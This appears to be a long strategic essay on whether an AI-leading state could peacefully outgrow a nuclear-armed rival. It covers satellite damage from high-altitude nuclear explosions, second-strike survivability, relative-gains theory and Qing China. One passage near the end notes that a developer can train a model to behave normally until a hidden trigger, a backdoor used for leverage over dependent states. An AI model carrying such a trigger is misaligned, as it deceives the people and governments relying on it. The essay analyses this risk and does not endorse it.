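How much a delay helps the laggard depends on whether its own AI keeps improving in the meantime. In the earlier model, a six-month head start gives a leader whose machines double every month 98.5% of the solar system. If sabotage delays the leader by six months, the two start together and each gets half. But if the sabotage led to a wider cyberwar that also stopped the laggard's AI from improving, the leader would keep its lead. A leader that had already filled most of the solar system would lose little from a six-month delay.

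The laggard would also need to be good enough at hacking. Kokotajlo expects cyberattacks on the leader to become much harder once its AI is further ahead, because that AI would be defending its networks. Sabotage is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the laggard has the least evidence that it needs to act.

### A nuclear explosion in low orbit

Satellites are an easier target than data centres, because they are outside the leader's territory and few have much protection. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, counts 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or went up in the following weeks. The test definitely damaged at least eight of them.

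Most of the damage took days or months. The American navigation satellite Transit 4B lost 22% of its solar power in under four weeks and then stopped transmitting. Britain's Ariel 1 had its first power failure after 104 hours. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, was launched the day after the test. One of its two command decoders began to fail within about a month, and the satellite stopped responding for good in February 1963. According to Scientific American, Telstar had passed through radiation 100 times stronger than normal.

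*The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites*, a RAND report (Snyder, Putney and colleagues, 2025), describes two ways the explosion harmed satellites. At 400 km there is too little air for a blast wave, so X-rays and other radiation travel outwards until something stops them. A weapon of about 110 kilotons or more puts up to a fifth of the satellites in low orbit at immediate risk. A bigger weapon gives those satellites a larger dose but reaches few others, because the Earth shields the rest.

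The slower effect reaches much further. The radioactive debris gives off fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps. The electrons bounce between north and south while drifting eastward, and within hours they form a shell around the planet. A satellite that crosses this shell on every orbit keeps absorbing radiation until its electronics or solar panels fail. The weapon could therefore disable a satellite even if it exploded on the far side of the Earth.

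Snyder and colleagues estimate that a satellite designed to last five years would last about six months if the explosion made the electrons around it ten times denser. It would last a few days if its dose rose a thousandfold. Some satellites would largely avoid the shell, which does not fill all of low orbit. The damage is hard to predict, and Conrad and colleagues put the uncertainty in some of these calculations at a factor of ten to a hundred.

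The leader could not simply launch replacements, because they would fly into the same radiation. The electrons from Starfish Prime had a mean lifetime of about 18 months. At that rate, radiation 100 times the normal level would fall to ten times normal after about three and a half years and to normal after about seven. Real belts fade less evenly, and some explosions have left belts that lasted only a month. Researchers are studying whether radio waves could clear the electrons sooner, but nobody has a working system.

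A determined leader could work around this. Snyder and colleagues think enough shielding would be too expensive for commercial satellites, but a leader with many times today's world output could afford more. Canada's Alouette 1 entered the Starfish belt in September 1962 and kept working for about ten years, because its builders had made it much tougher than it needed to be. The leader could also put its data centres in higher orbits, since an explosion at 400 km would have almost no effect on satellites in geostationary orbit.

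Spacecraft on their way to the Moon would suffer less than those that stay in low orbit, because they would pass through the electrons quickly. They already pass quickly through the Van Allen belts, the zones of radiation that the Earth's magnetic field holds naturally. So a nuclear explosion would be a serious threat to a system like Starmind but less of a threat to a lunar mine. If SpaceX spread a million Starmind satellites evenly across the altitudes it plans, between 13% and 18% of them would be in direct view of an explosion at 400 km. The rest would face the electrons. Satellites that lost power could no longer steer, and collisions among them would leave debris that could outlast the radiation, especially near 1,000 km.

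### Russia's reported weapon and who would use one

The United States believes that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denies. The Outer Space Treaty bans such weapons in orbit. Cosmos-2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022, has attracted particular suspicion. It orbits inside the inner Van Allen belt, far above most satellites in low orbit. Defense One (2024) reports that American analysts appear to think the planned weapon would fill this belt with extra electrons and make parts of low orbit dangerous for satellites. Russia has described Cosmos-2553 as a test of how equipment withstands radiation, but The Space Review objects that its orbit is unsuitable for that. None of this shows that the satellite carries a warhead.

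A laggard wouldn't need a weapon in orbit. The United States launched the Starfish Prime warhead on a missile from a small island and detonated it at about 400 km. Long-range nuclear missiles fly well above that altitude on the way to their targets, so a state that has them could probably adapt one to detonate in space.

Whether the laggard would want to do this depends on how much it has in orbit itself. The Georgetown Security Studies Review says the United States would lose far more than Russia or China, with nearly 3,000 satellites against hundreds for each of them, and suggests that an increasingly desperate adversary might find this imbalance attractive. The gap has since widened, with more than 11,000 Starlink satellites now in orbit. War on the Rocks describes commercial satellites as a tempting target for countries at a disadvantage in space, long before a conflict reaches nuclear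 exchange. SpaceNews quotes a report that describes a scenario in which Russia or China decides that exploding a single nuclear weapon in low orbit would be the most effective limited use of its arsenal.

China would lose more than Russia from a nuclear detonation in space, and North Korea would lose almost nothing. China has well over a thousand satellites and a crewed space station in low orbit, and it wants to build its own data centres there. The option becomes less attractive to a laggard as its own space industry grows. Every other country would suffer too, including those the laggard might want to trade with. The United States chose the time and place of its Starfish Prime test, and the test still damaged American satellites and an ally's.

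The leader would find it hard to make a believable nuclear threat to protect its satellites. Radiation in orbit would kill few people, perhaps only a space station's crew, and if the leader destroyed the laggard's cities in return, it would lose its own. The laggard has much the same problem when it threatens nuclear war over a mine on the Moon. The leader could still respond by destroying the laggard's satellites, sinking its ships or cutting off its trade. It might also mistake the explosion for the start of a larger nuclear attack, and that possibility keeps r well above zero.

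### When the leader's expansion is most exposed

Until industry in space can build itself from material found there, everything it uses has to be launched from Earth. American rockets launch mainly from a few coastal sites in Florida, California and Texas. China's main launch sites are three inland bases and one on the island of Hainan. Launch pads are large, fragile and full of fuel, and a submarine offshore could hit the coastal ones with conventional missiles.

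In 2016 a Falcon 9 rocket exploded during fuelling at Cape Canaveral, and the pad was out of use for 15 months, but SpaceX was launching again from another site within five months. To stop launches, the laggard would have to hit every important pad and keep hitting them as the leader rebuilt. These pads are on the leader's own territory, so attacking them would be much more dangerous for the laggard than an attack in orbit.

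The frontier is more exposed than the six-step argument implies. Its second premise is that nuclear threats do not credibly protect what nobody holds, and the leader's early claims are poorly protected for the same reason. The first solar collectors, lunar mines and orbital data centres are outside the leader's borders, depend on a few launch sites and low orbit, and are worth too little to justify a nuclear war. The laggard may therefore be able to attack them successfully, even if it cannot credibly threaten to destroy the leader over them.

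The exposed period might be long or very short. If space industry depends on rockets from Earth for 20 years, the laggard has 20 years to interfere. If the leader can land a factory that copies itself every month from local material, a few successful launches might be enough. The laggard would then have to act before those launches or hunt for the factories across the solar system. Once industry can sustain itself in space, closing low orbit would cut the leader's government off from its factories without stopping them from growing. It might also keep the laggard from expanding into space itself. The laggard could still threaten the leader's cities and demand that it shut the factories down, but that would be compellence, which would face the usual difficulties.

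Closing low orbit wouldn't stop growth on Earth either. A leader that doubled its output every year could go from a quarter of world output to 90% in five years without launching anything. The laggard might keep space unclaimed until its technology caught up, but its share of world output would collapse in the meantime. To prevent that, it would have to attack the leader's industry at home, where r is highest.

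Any of these attacks would also make the laggard the aggressor, since the leader in the argument has taken nothing that belonged to it. The laggard could lose trading partners and give the leader a reason to blockade it or to put weapons in orbit for protection. But such a conflict would also cast doubt on the conclusion that the leader never has to coerce its rival. A leader that had to sink submarines and shoot down missiles to keep its launch sites open might still end up with nearly everything, but not peacefully.

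The laggard might gain more by trading its power to disrupt the expansion for a share of the gains than by using that power. Fearon describes a custom in European diplomacy called compensation, under which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they would have less reason to attack. A leader could offer the laggard launch capacity, AI chips or part ownership of the first factories in space. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a forum proposal, goes further and would build on MAIM to put computing power under an international organisation, initially with rules like those of the European Coal and Steel Community. If the laggard threatens an attack to get any such deal, it is making a compellent demand, which the leader might refuse for fear of more demands. The laggard would also need to receive its share early and in working equipment, because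 both its power to disrupt and the leader's reason to keep a promise would fade as the leader's factories spread.

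## Whether the laggard's deterrent would survive

A laggard that allows the expansion is relying on its arsenal to protect what it already has. The first premise depends on the arsenal continuing to work, which Davidson doubted in his reply to Winter-Levy. If he is right, the leader will one day be able to dictate terms to the laggard, and the distinction between what the laggard owns and what nobody owns will no longer matter much.

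### Three ways to defeat a second strike

A leader could destroy the laggard's weapons before the laggard fires them, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed each of these with 80,000 Hours and found a serious obstacle to all of them.

The leader would have to find the weapons before it could destroy them. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the leader would have to find every submarine at once, along with every mobile launcher on land. The United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

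Command links are hard to cut because states build so many of them. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Even killing a whole government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union designed a system to retaliate automatically. Winter-Levy is most uncertain about cyberattacks, which might at least delay a response.

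Missile defence has to cope with warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and decoys that cost much less than the interceptors fired at them. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is about $175 billion a year, more than five times North Korea's national income.

The leader also could not rehearse the attack on the laggard's real submarines or networks, because the laggard might think the attack had begun. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an untested operation, and he cannot see how even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the odds.

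To defeat the laggard's deterrent, the leader would have to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose the laggard has 300 warheads, and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one, on the ground or in flight. On average three get through, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a 95% chance of losing no city, the leader would need a more than 99.98% chance of stopping each warhead. This calculation assumes that the warheads succeed or fail independently, but one mistake could let many through together, for instance if the leader had missed a submarine.

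Strategists disagree about whether a leader needs to be that thorough. Winter-Levy said most academics think an attack has failed if even a tenth of a large arsenal survives. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that assumption, a leader could gain some power over the laggard well before being able to disarm it completely.

### The case that a large AI lead would be enough

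Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that overcoming these obstacles is physically possible but has been too expensive. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the race, but would win it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mainly by doing the engineering and paperwork, without any progress in robotics.

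In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rivals. Pimpale considers only the United States and China capable of this, and does not assume that either will be ahead.

His example depends on the laggard's costs staying the same. If its AI is only six months behind, the laggard's missiles and decoys will get cheaper too. Pimpale replies that the side with better AI can answer each countermeasure faster than the other side can think of a new one. He also accepts that at some point people could not run experiments fast enough to test all the AI's ideas, which would slow the leader down.

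But the growth in the third premise would help the leader even if interceptors stayed expensive. Suppose an interceptor still costs ten times as much as a missile, and the laggard spends 2% of its output on missiles. A leader with twice the laggard's output would have to spend 10% of its own output to keep up, while a leader with 90 times the laggard's output would have to spend about 0.2%. So although the high price of missile defence protects a laggard well against a rival of similar size, it offers almost no protection against the leader in the six-step argument.

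Fearon, like Winter-Levy, doubts that size matters this much and cites North Korea. That case is weak evidence about a rival with enough robot labour to try every approach at once. But Fearon also notes that a nuclear weapon can be delivered without a missile, so even a perfect missile shield would not make the leader safe.

Much would depend on how fast the laggard could adapt. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that the first of America's new missile submarines will have taken 11 years to build. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If Pimpale's estimate of two to five years is right, a laggard working at that speed would be too late. Generous and colleagues think that preparing many different ways of retaliating would be safer than continuing to repair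 the existing ones, and that constant innovation could probably preserve a deterrent.

Some defences are much quicker because they need no advanced technology. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government could let more people order a launch, or set its weapons to fire automatically unless someone regularly cancelled the order. It could even threaten to blow up its stockpile at home and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. They add that these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely, so the laggard might keep its deterrent and still be less safe than it is now.

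The laggard would also have to know that its arsenal was in danger. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a rival could see the leader building a huge missile defence, but might not notice that the leader had become better at analysing intelligence it already collected.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a deterrent mainly gives a state time, and that only a state with its own AI can use that time well. According to the essay, China's deterrent would probably survive an American lead, because China could use its own AI to improve its forces. The essay's outlook for Russia and the smaller nuclear powers is much more pessimistic. If China led, the United States would have the same advantage that the essay attributes to China as the laggard.

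Winter-Levy and Lalwani probably have the stronger argument for the next decade or two, provided the lag in AI stays at a few months. One expert Winter-Levy cited expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But in the earlier example of growth at 30% a year, the leader takes about 21 years to reach 99% of world output. The first premise holds only if the deterrent lasts well beyond that point, against a leader far larger than any strategists have studied.

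### If the leader's industry is off Earth

A laggard's missiles could also work perfectly and still deter less, if the leader had less to lose. Tan gives a formula for a nuclear standoff in which attacking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the attack disarms the other side, I is the cost of attacking, and D is the damage from retaliation if the attack fails. With π at 0.9, I at 1 and D at 100, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 12. If the leader had moved so much off Earth that D fell to 10, that threshold would drop to a little over 2.

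The leader could move its industry to space fairly quickly if machines there could copy themselves. Suppose they start with a thousandth of the capacity of the leader's industry on Earth, which stays the same size. If they double every year, they match it in ten years and are 100 times larger in 17. If they double every month, they reach that size in 17 months. A nuclear war that destroyed every factory on Earth would then cut the leader's output by 1%.

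This assumes that the factories are far away and need nothing from Earth. Industry in low orbit would still be exposed, and *Nuclear Threat in Low Earth Orbit*, an article in the Space Force Journal, values the equipment already there at hundreds of billions of dollars. The laggard might also follow the leader farther into space. Fearon mentions that a worried state could hide nuclear weapons in remote orbits, although the Outer Space Treaty forbids this.

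Moving the people would be much harder. About 340 million people live in the United States and 1.4 billion in China, while about ten live in orbit. At 100 kilograms each, including luggage, half the American population would weigh 17 million tonnes. At the 2025 rate, the world's rockets would take more than 5,000 years to launch that much. To do it in 30 years, they would have to carry about 180 times as much each year. A launch industry that doubled every year could reach that rate in under eight years, so a leader with explosive growth might manage the transport. It would also have to build homes for 170 million people and persuade them to leave Earth.

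If the leader moved its factories off Earth but its people stayed, its government would probably still be unwilling to lose its cities. Greater Los Angeles produces about 5% of American output, but no president would give it up just because the other 95% would survive. North Korea can deter the United States by threatening a few cities because Americans live in them. As long as most of the leader's voters, officials and their families live on Earth, moving the factories removes only a small part of what the laggard can threaten.

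A comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that AI systems would be different because their owner could spread them over many places and restore them from backups, so a side made up of AIs might accept losing 99% of what it had if its enemy lost everything. The essay's author agreed that this applied to anyone who cared mainly about the long run, and thought democracies would be easier to threaten because they value their civilians. But the author worried that automation could change this. A government that no longer needed its citizens to work or fight would lose one practical reason to protect them, and rulers with a safe place to go might take more risks with everyone else.

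The leader could gain from moving its industry into space even if it would never accept losing a city. A crisis between nuclear powers favours the side that will run the higher risk, and a leader that could rebuild from space after a war might run a little more. That might win it a dispute over trade or a distant island, but it probably would not make the laggard's government give up power, because that government would run almost any risk to survive.

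### From outgrowing to coercion

In the six-step argument, the leader takes the frontier while the laggard's missiles still work. If the leader could disarm the laggard before expanding, it could demand what it wanted and would not need to outgrow the laggard peacefully.

If the leader expands into space first, the expansion itself could weaken the laggard's deterrent. The leader needs cheap rockets, mass-produced satellites and robot factories for industry in space, and it would need the same things for a much larger missile defence. It could acquire them for commercial reasons and only later notice their military use. Pimpale thinks a leader able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage even if it never attacked, and in the longer piece he suggests that a laggard that knew it could not survive a war might give in without one. In that case, outgrowing the laggard peacefully would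 have been a step towards coercing it.

A laggard that foresaw this would have more reason to resist early. In the earlier inequality, it attacked only to gain a share of the frontier. Now suppose the frontier is worth nothing to it, but it sees a probability p that the leader will eventually disarm it and take everything it has. With q again the chance that an attack stops the leader, and r the chance that it brings ruin at once, attacking gives the laggard a better chance of keeping what it has when

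p > r / (q + r − qr)

The table uses the same invented values of q and r as before.

| Kind of attack | p must be more than |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike on the leader's industry | 95% |
| Conventional strike on its data centres | 59% |
| Nuclear explosion in low orbit | 36% |
| Covert sabotage | 17% |

Fear of being disarmed later would justify a nuclear strike only if the laggard were almost certain of being disarmed, but a one-in-six chance would justify sabotage. The formula assumes that a disarmed laggard loses everything, which overstates the loss if the leader wants little from it. The formula also leaves out the laggard's safest choice, which is to reduce p (the chance of being disarmed) by spending more on its deterrent, without attacking anyone.

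Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". They think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. A factory or a lunar mine would look harmless for a long time. But Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, lists a massive gap in growth rates, alongside a threat to a state's deterrent, among the things that could lead the state to strike first.

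The leader could try to reassure the laggard by signing a treaty to limit its missile defences. Pimpale doubts that it would, because only the laggard would gain. Early on, however, the leader might gain too, because a treaty might protect its first installations in space while they are still easy to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, when each could have overwhelmed the other's. The United States withdrew 30 years later, when Russia was much weaker, and Russia has since developed nuclear weapons designed to get around American defences. A laggard offered a similar treaty would need a reason to believe that the leader would stay in it once the leader's factories were out of reach.

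## What a state loses when its share shrinks

If its arsenal continues to work, the laggard keeps its territory and government, and it may become far richer than it is now. Davidson's essay for Forethought describes people whom others have outgrown as having "fallen into economic irrelevance". They produce a negligible share of total output, but they aren't necessarily worse off.

A laggard's output could rise tenfold, from 25 units to 250, while its share of world output fell from 25% to 1%, if the leader's output rose from 75 to 24,750. Over 30 years, that would take growth of about 8% a year for the laggard, a little slower than China in its fastest decades, and about 21% for the leader. If the laggard's population hadn't changed, its people would be ten times richer, and the country would produce two and a half times what the whole world produced at the start. Its government could double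 spending on nuclear weapons, and the share of national output spent on them would still fall to a fifth of what it was. But the leader could match the laggard's entire output using only about 1% of its own.

### Why a richer state might still object

Scholars of international relations would call the laggard's extra 225 units an absolute gain. A relative gain is an improvement in a state's position compared with another state's, and on that measure the laggard has lost badly. Realists expect states to care about relative gains because they think states have to look after themselves when no world government will protect them. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that the rival school, which puts more faith in international institutions, had misunderstood how the lack of a world government discourages cooperation. A state may turn down a profitable deal because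 its partner would profit more and could later use the advantage against it.

Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it minds the gap. In the example, V is 225 and W is 24,675. If k is 0, the laggard has every reason to be pleased. If k is only 0.01, U falls below zero, and the laggard would rather that neither economy had grown at all. The formula probably exaggerates at this scale, because a rival 99 times larger is not obviously ten times as frightening as one that is ten times larger.

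### When force is too expensive to use

Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this to how economists think about firms. They assume that a firm wants to maximise its profit whether it has many competitors or none. A monopolist has the same goal as any other firm but charges more because its circumstances differ.

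The states in Powell's model likewise care only about their own wealth. They first decide whether to cooperate, which may enrich one more than the other, and can later fight. If fighting costs little enough, the state that gained more can use its advantage to attack, so the other refuses to cooperate. If fighting costs too much, the state that gained less can keep its gain, and both cooperate. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, therefore disputed Grieco's claim that a state's utility must include a term for relative gains. That may hold in one model but not in all of them.

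Nuclear weapons are the most obvious way to make fighting too destructive to be worthwhile. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, called the long peace among the major powers after 1945 unprecedented, and thought the caution of the two superpowers almost as unusual. Under the argument's first premise, the laggard has this kind of safety. By Powell's reasoning, a laggard that can rely on it has much less reason to mind its falling share. This makes the fifth premise more plausible, since a state with little to fear has little reason to attack. But it also makes the conclusion less alarming, because the laggard could end up with 1% of the total and be content.

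The laggard would have to stay content despite any doubt about the future. Suppose it can allow the leader's expansion and produce 250 units, or block it and stay at 25. If it allows the expansion, the leader may later disarm it and take everything. A government that cared only about expected output would accept up to a 90% chance of this. A government that cared mostly about surviving, and valued producing 250 units only 10% more than producing 25, would accept no more than about 9%. So even a modest risk that the laggard's arsenal will stop working could bring back the fear that Grieco describes.

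The fear could also return suddenly. Powell (1996) relates the probability of war to the difference between how states currently divide the benefits and how they would divide them if the division matched their power. When the two are close, fighting would produce much the same result as peace, so it isn't worth the losses. A leader with 99% of world output might still have only 6% of the world's land, roughly what the United States and China each have now. While the laggard's deterrent works, the leader can't expect to gain land by fighting. If the deterrent failed, the gap that had grown for decades between the leader's power and its land would suddenly matter, and the leader would be the state with a reason to change borders.

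States could also still use force in space, because neither side can credibly threaten nuclear war over a mining site. A laggard that expected to fight over asteroids would have good reason to care how many ships the leader could build, even if its own capital were safe.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter less when there are more. A state that refuses a good deal with one partner may fall behind all the others that accept. Several laggards might therefore compete to buy the leader's AI, each afraid of being poorer than its neighbours. But as the leader approaches 99% of the total, the differences among the laggards become trivial compared with how far they all trail the leader, and the situation looks more like Snidal's two-state case.

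In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important reasons to care about relative gains. Some evidence suggests that people do have other reasons. In 1990 Robert Reich, later the American labour secretary, described an informal exercise in which he asked groups of Americans to choose between two futures. In the first, the American economy would grow by 25% over a decade and Japan's by 75%. In the second, America's would grow by 8% and Japan's by about 10%. Every group except the economists preferred the second. Japan was an ally without nuclear weapons, so the people who gave up most of their country's growth are unlikely to have feared a Japanese invasion.

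Jervis later asked whether being the leading power still mattered. Huntington (1993), in *Why International Primacy Matters*, replied that it did. He argued that economic power becomes more important when major states are unlikely to fight, because it then does more to determine who gets their way. If that is right, nuclear deterrence could make the laggard's share more important.

### What a safe country would lose

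A country's living standards depend mainly on what it produces and can buy, and most useful things are not in fixed supply. The laggard can have a thousand robot surgeons even if the leader has a million. By contrast, *Absolute Gains or Relative Gains* argues that states can divide anything important enough to fight over, so one side can get more only if the other gets less. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India. Goodwill may have followed, but India had accepted less land than it wanted. Sunlit ridges, low orbits and votes in international bodies are limited in the same way as that land.

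Scarce goods would also become more expensive. Suppose there are 100 units of a good that nobody can make more of, and everyone spends a tenth of their output on it. At the start, total spending is 10, so each unit costs 0.1 and the laggard buys 25. By the end, total spending is 2,500 and each unit costs 25. The laggard's income has risen tenfold, but the price has risen 250-fold, so the laggard can afford only one unit.

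That happens only if the laggard has to buy. If it already owned 25 of the units, they would now be worth 625, or two and a half times its annual output. So the arsenal might protect the laggard from rising prices for its own farmland and minerals, and might even make it rich as their owner, but it would not make a place on the Moon cheaper.

A state's influence over international rules would depend partly on its share of world output. Russia, with about 2%, has the same veto in the UN Security Council as the United States. At the IMF, votes partly follow economic size. The United States has about 16.5% of them, enough to block major decisions, which need 85%. If votes depended only on output, a leader with 99% of it could pass any decision alone. Much rule-making also happens through markets. Foreign manufacturers follow the European Union's product standards because they want its 450 million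 customers, but few would redesign a robot for a country with 1% of the world's spending.

Hegemonic stability theory, as summarised in a 2020 publication from NDU Press, the publisher of the American National Defense University, holds that a dominant state writes rules that suit it, but that those rules depend on its military strength and its willingness to use it. On this theory, the leader could not impose its rules inside the laggard's borders while the laggard's deterrent held. It could still write the rules for almost everyone else, and the laggard's companies would have to follow them abroad.

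Dependence on the leader would be more dangerous, because nuclear weapons have not always protected states from economic pressure. In 1956, four years after its first nuclear test, Britain invaded Egypt with France and Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States, whose economy was several times larger, refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. The Soviet Union also made threats, but most historians give more weight to the financial pressure. Britain's nuclear weapons gave it no way to resist that pressure because its survival was not at stake.

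A laggard that ran its ministries and power stations on the leader's AI might be more exposed than Britain was. Carl Shulman, a researcher, told 80,000 Hours that Russia and China cannot reliably find every flaw in a large commercial program such as Windows. AI is harder to check, since a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular signal. The laggard would have limited ability to inspect the leader's systems, and the leader might withhold the weights to keep its bargaining power. Shulman thinks this problem would be relatively easy to solve once the technology is mature and each country can train its own AI. The laggard's dependence would therefore be worst while the two sides were dividing up the frontier.

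The leader in Davidson's scenario keeps its best technology at home, which would limit this dependence. The American government, by contrast, currently wants to sell its technology abroad, and White House economists describe the administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports make customers dependent but also help them catch up, so a leader would have to decide how much catching up to accept in exchange for the dependence.

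Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that a powerful state has trouble promising not to exploit a dominant economic position. A weaker state may prefer war to living with this, even if it is a rising power. War is more likely when the weaker state has a small sphere of influence and few institutions restrain the stronger one. They illustrate the theory with the Second World War. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and it attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the Americans cut off the supply. A leader with nuclear weapons could punish such an attack far more severely, so a laggard today would probably be more careful. But under this theory, even a secure state has a reason to resent a small share, because the leader could leave it much worse off without attacking it. Powell's model leaves this reason out.

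The laggard would also lose much of its say over what happens in space. It could still withhold its agreement in the UN committee on space, which works by consensus, just as it could with 25% of world output. But it would have little practical influence over where the leader put its collectors, especially once its ability to interfere with launches stopped mattering.

### How much is enough?

How serious these losses are depends partly on what the laggard's leaders want. A modest amount of wealth is enough for some goals, such as good hospitals, safe borders and the survival of a language. For other goals, no fixed amount is enough. A government that wants as many people as possible to live under its religion or political system could always use the resources of another star, and one that wants to be first would be dissatisfied with any amount if another state had more.

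With 1% of the solar system, the laggard would have plenty for the modest goals. One per cent of the Sun's output is about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Shared among eight billion people, it would give each of them more than 20 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. A laggard with those goals would lose very little if its share fell from 25% to 1%. It would lose more if it got nothing in space and had to live on the Earth's resources, though even those could be enough for a comfortable country.

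The same drop would matter a great deal to a government whose goals grow with resources. If it valued every unit equally, it would prefer a 2% chance of all 25,000 units to a certain 1% share of 250, because the gamble is worth 500 on average. A government with modest goals would refuse that gamble, since it would be risking its country for more than it could use. Powell's model is therefore much less reassuring about an ambitious laggard. Such a government would not accept 1% even if it were completely safe, and it might gamble on stopping the leader.

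The leader could exploit the difference if it was the more ambitious state. It would give up almost nothing by guaranteeing 1% to a laggard with modest goals, and the laggard might get nearly everything it wanted. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* recommends looking for goals that benefit every side without anyone giving up a core interest, and argues that even competition for resources need not be zero-sum. Each watt of sunlight can go to only one user, but users may value it very differently, so an unequal division can satisfy both.

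The same essay warns that a state that thinks it is losing an AI race, rightly or wrongly, might see an existential threat and consider using nuclear weapons. Such a government may not calculate how much energy its people need. It may also doubt that its successors will be so easily satisfied, or that the leader will honour the guarantee.

### Qing China

China under the Qing dynasty is the most useful example of a very large economy that others overtook. On Maddison's estimates, it produced about 22% of world output in 1700 and 33% in 1820. Its share then fell to 17% in 1870 and 9% in 1913, just after the dynasty's collapse. The early figures are rough, because Maddison multiplied population estimates by income per head, which he guessed had barely changed for centuries.

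Most of the decline in China's share came from growth elsewhere. Between 1820 and 1870, China's output fell by about 17% while the rest of the world's nearly doubled. If China's output had stayed the same, its share would still have dropped from 33% to 20%. The fall in its output lowered its share by another three percentage points. Much of that fall was probably due to the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed at least 20 million people. By 1913, China's output was slightly higher than in 1820, but the rest of the world's had grown more than fivefold.

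Foreign powers also took territory, port access and money from China by force. Britain won Hong Kong island and access to five ports in the war of 1839–42. British and French troops reached Beijing in 1860 and burned the Summer Palace, and Russia used the crisis to acquire a large part of Manchuria. Japan took Taiwan in 1895. The four largest indemnities imposed on China between 1842 and 1901 came to about 700 million taels of silver before interest, or roughly a quarter of one year's national income in the 1880s. The payments were a much heavier burden on the government, which owed Japan more than twice its yearly revenue after 1895.

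These losses are far too small to explain a fivefold difference in growth directly. Coercion might still have done more damage indirectly, since the treaties held China's tariffs at about 5% and the debts left less money for railways. But Japan also had to accept low tariffs, and it still industrialised. Nobody knows how fast China would have grown without coercion, but to keep its 33% share it would have had to grow as fast as the industrialising economies.

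An arsenal would probably have made Britain and France much more reluctant to march on Beijing. It might not have protected Hong Kong, a thinly populated island far from the capital, and it would have done little for Chinese influence in Korea, over which the war with Japan began. It also would not have made Chinese factories as productive as British ones. It might even have slowed reform, because the defeats helped persuade officials to build modern shipyards and weapons factories in the 1860s. So an arsenal could have spared China much of the coercion while leaving most of the fall in its share unchanged.

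The laggard in the six-step argument does better than China did between 1820 and 1913. Its people become ten times richer, while China's income per head fell slightly over that period, on Maddison's figures. The Qing also lost wars partly because they had fallen behind economically, and that danger is why relative gains mattered so much before nuclear weapons.

### Whether 99% counts as a decisive strategic advantage

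Bostrom's definition requires a lead sufficient for "complete world domination", which the leader lacks if a laggard with a working arsenal can still refuse to obey. The laggard can shelter the leader's enemies, turn away its inspectors and threaten its cities. Its 250 units of output would also fund a lot of research. If the leader wanted to rid the world of engineered plagues or some dangerous kind of AI, one country's refusal could make the effort fail.

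History supports this side too. In 1945 the United States had about half of the world's manufacturing and the only atomic bombs, but it could not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. In Project Syndicate's *Has Economic Power Replaced Military Might?*, Joseph Nye criticises people who treat China's rising share of output as a shift in global power without considering military power. The United States was the world's largest economy for decades before it became a military superpower.

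A leader might want domination so that it could decide how people use the world's resources and make sure that no rival could ever reverse the decision. The best case for the other answer is that a leader with 99% of everything could do nearly all of that without giving the laggard a single order. Davidson suggests that a country with more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources could plausibly go on to control everything beyond it. The definition also requires only advantages sufficient to achieve domination, so if such wealth would eventually let the leader disarm the laggard, the leader might already have a decisive advantage that it has not used.

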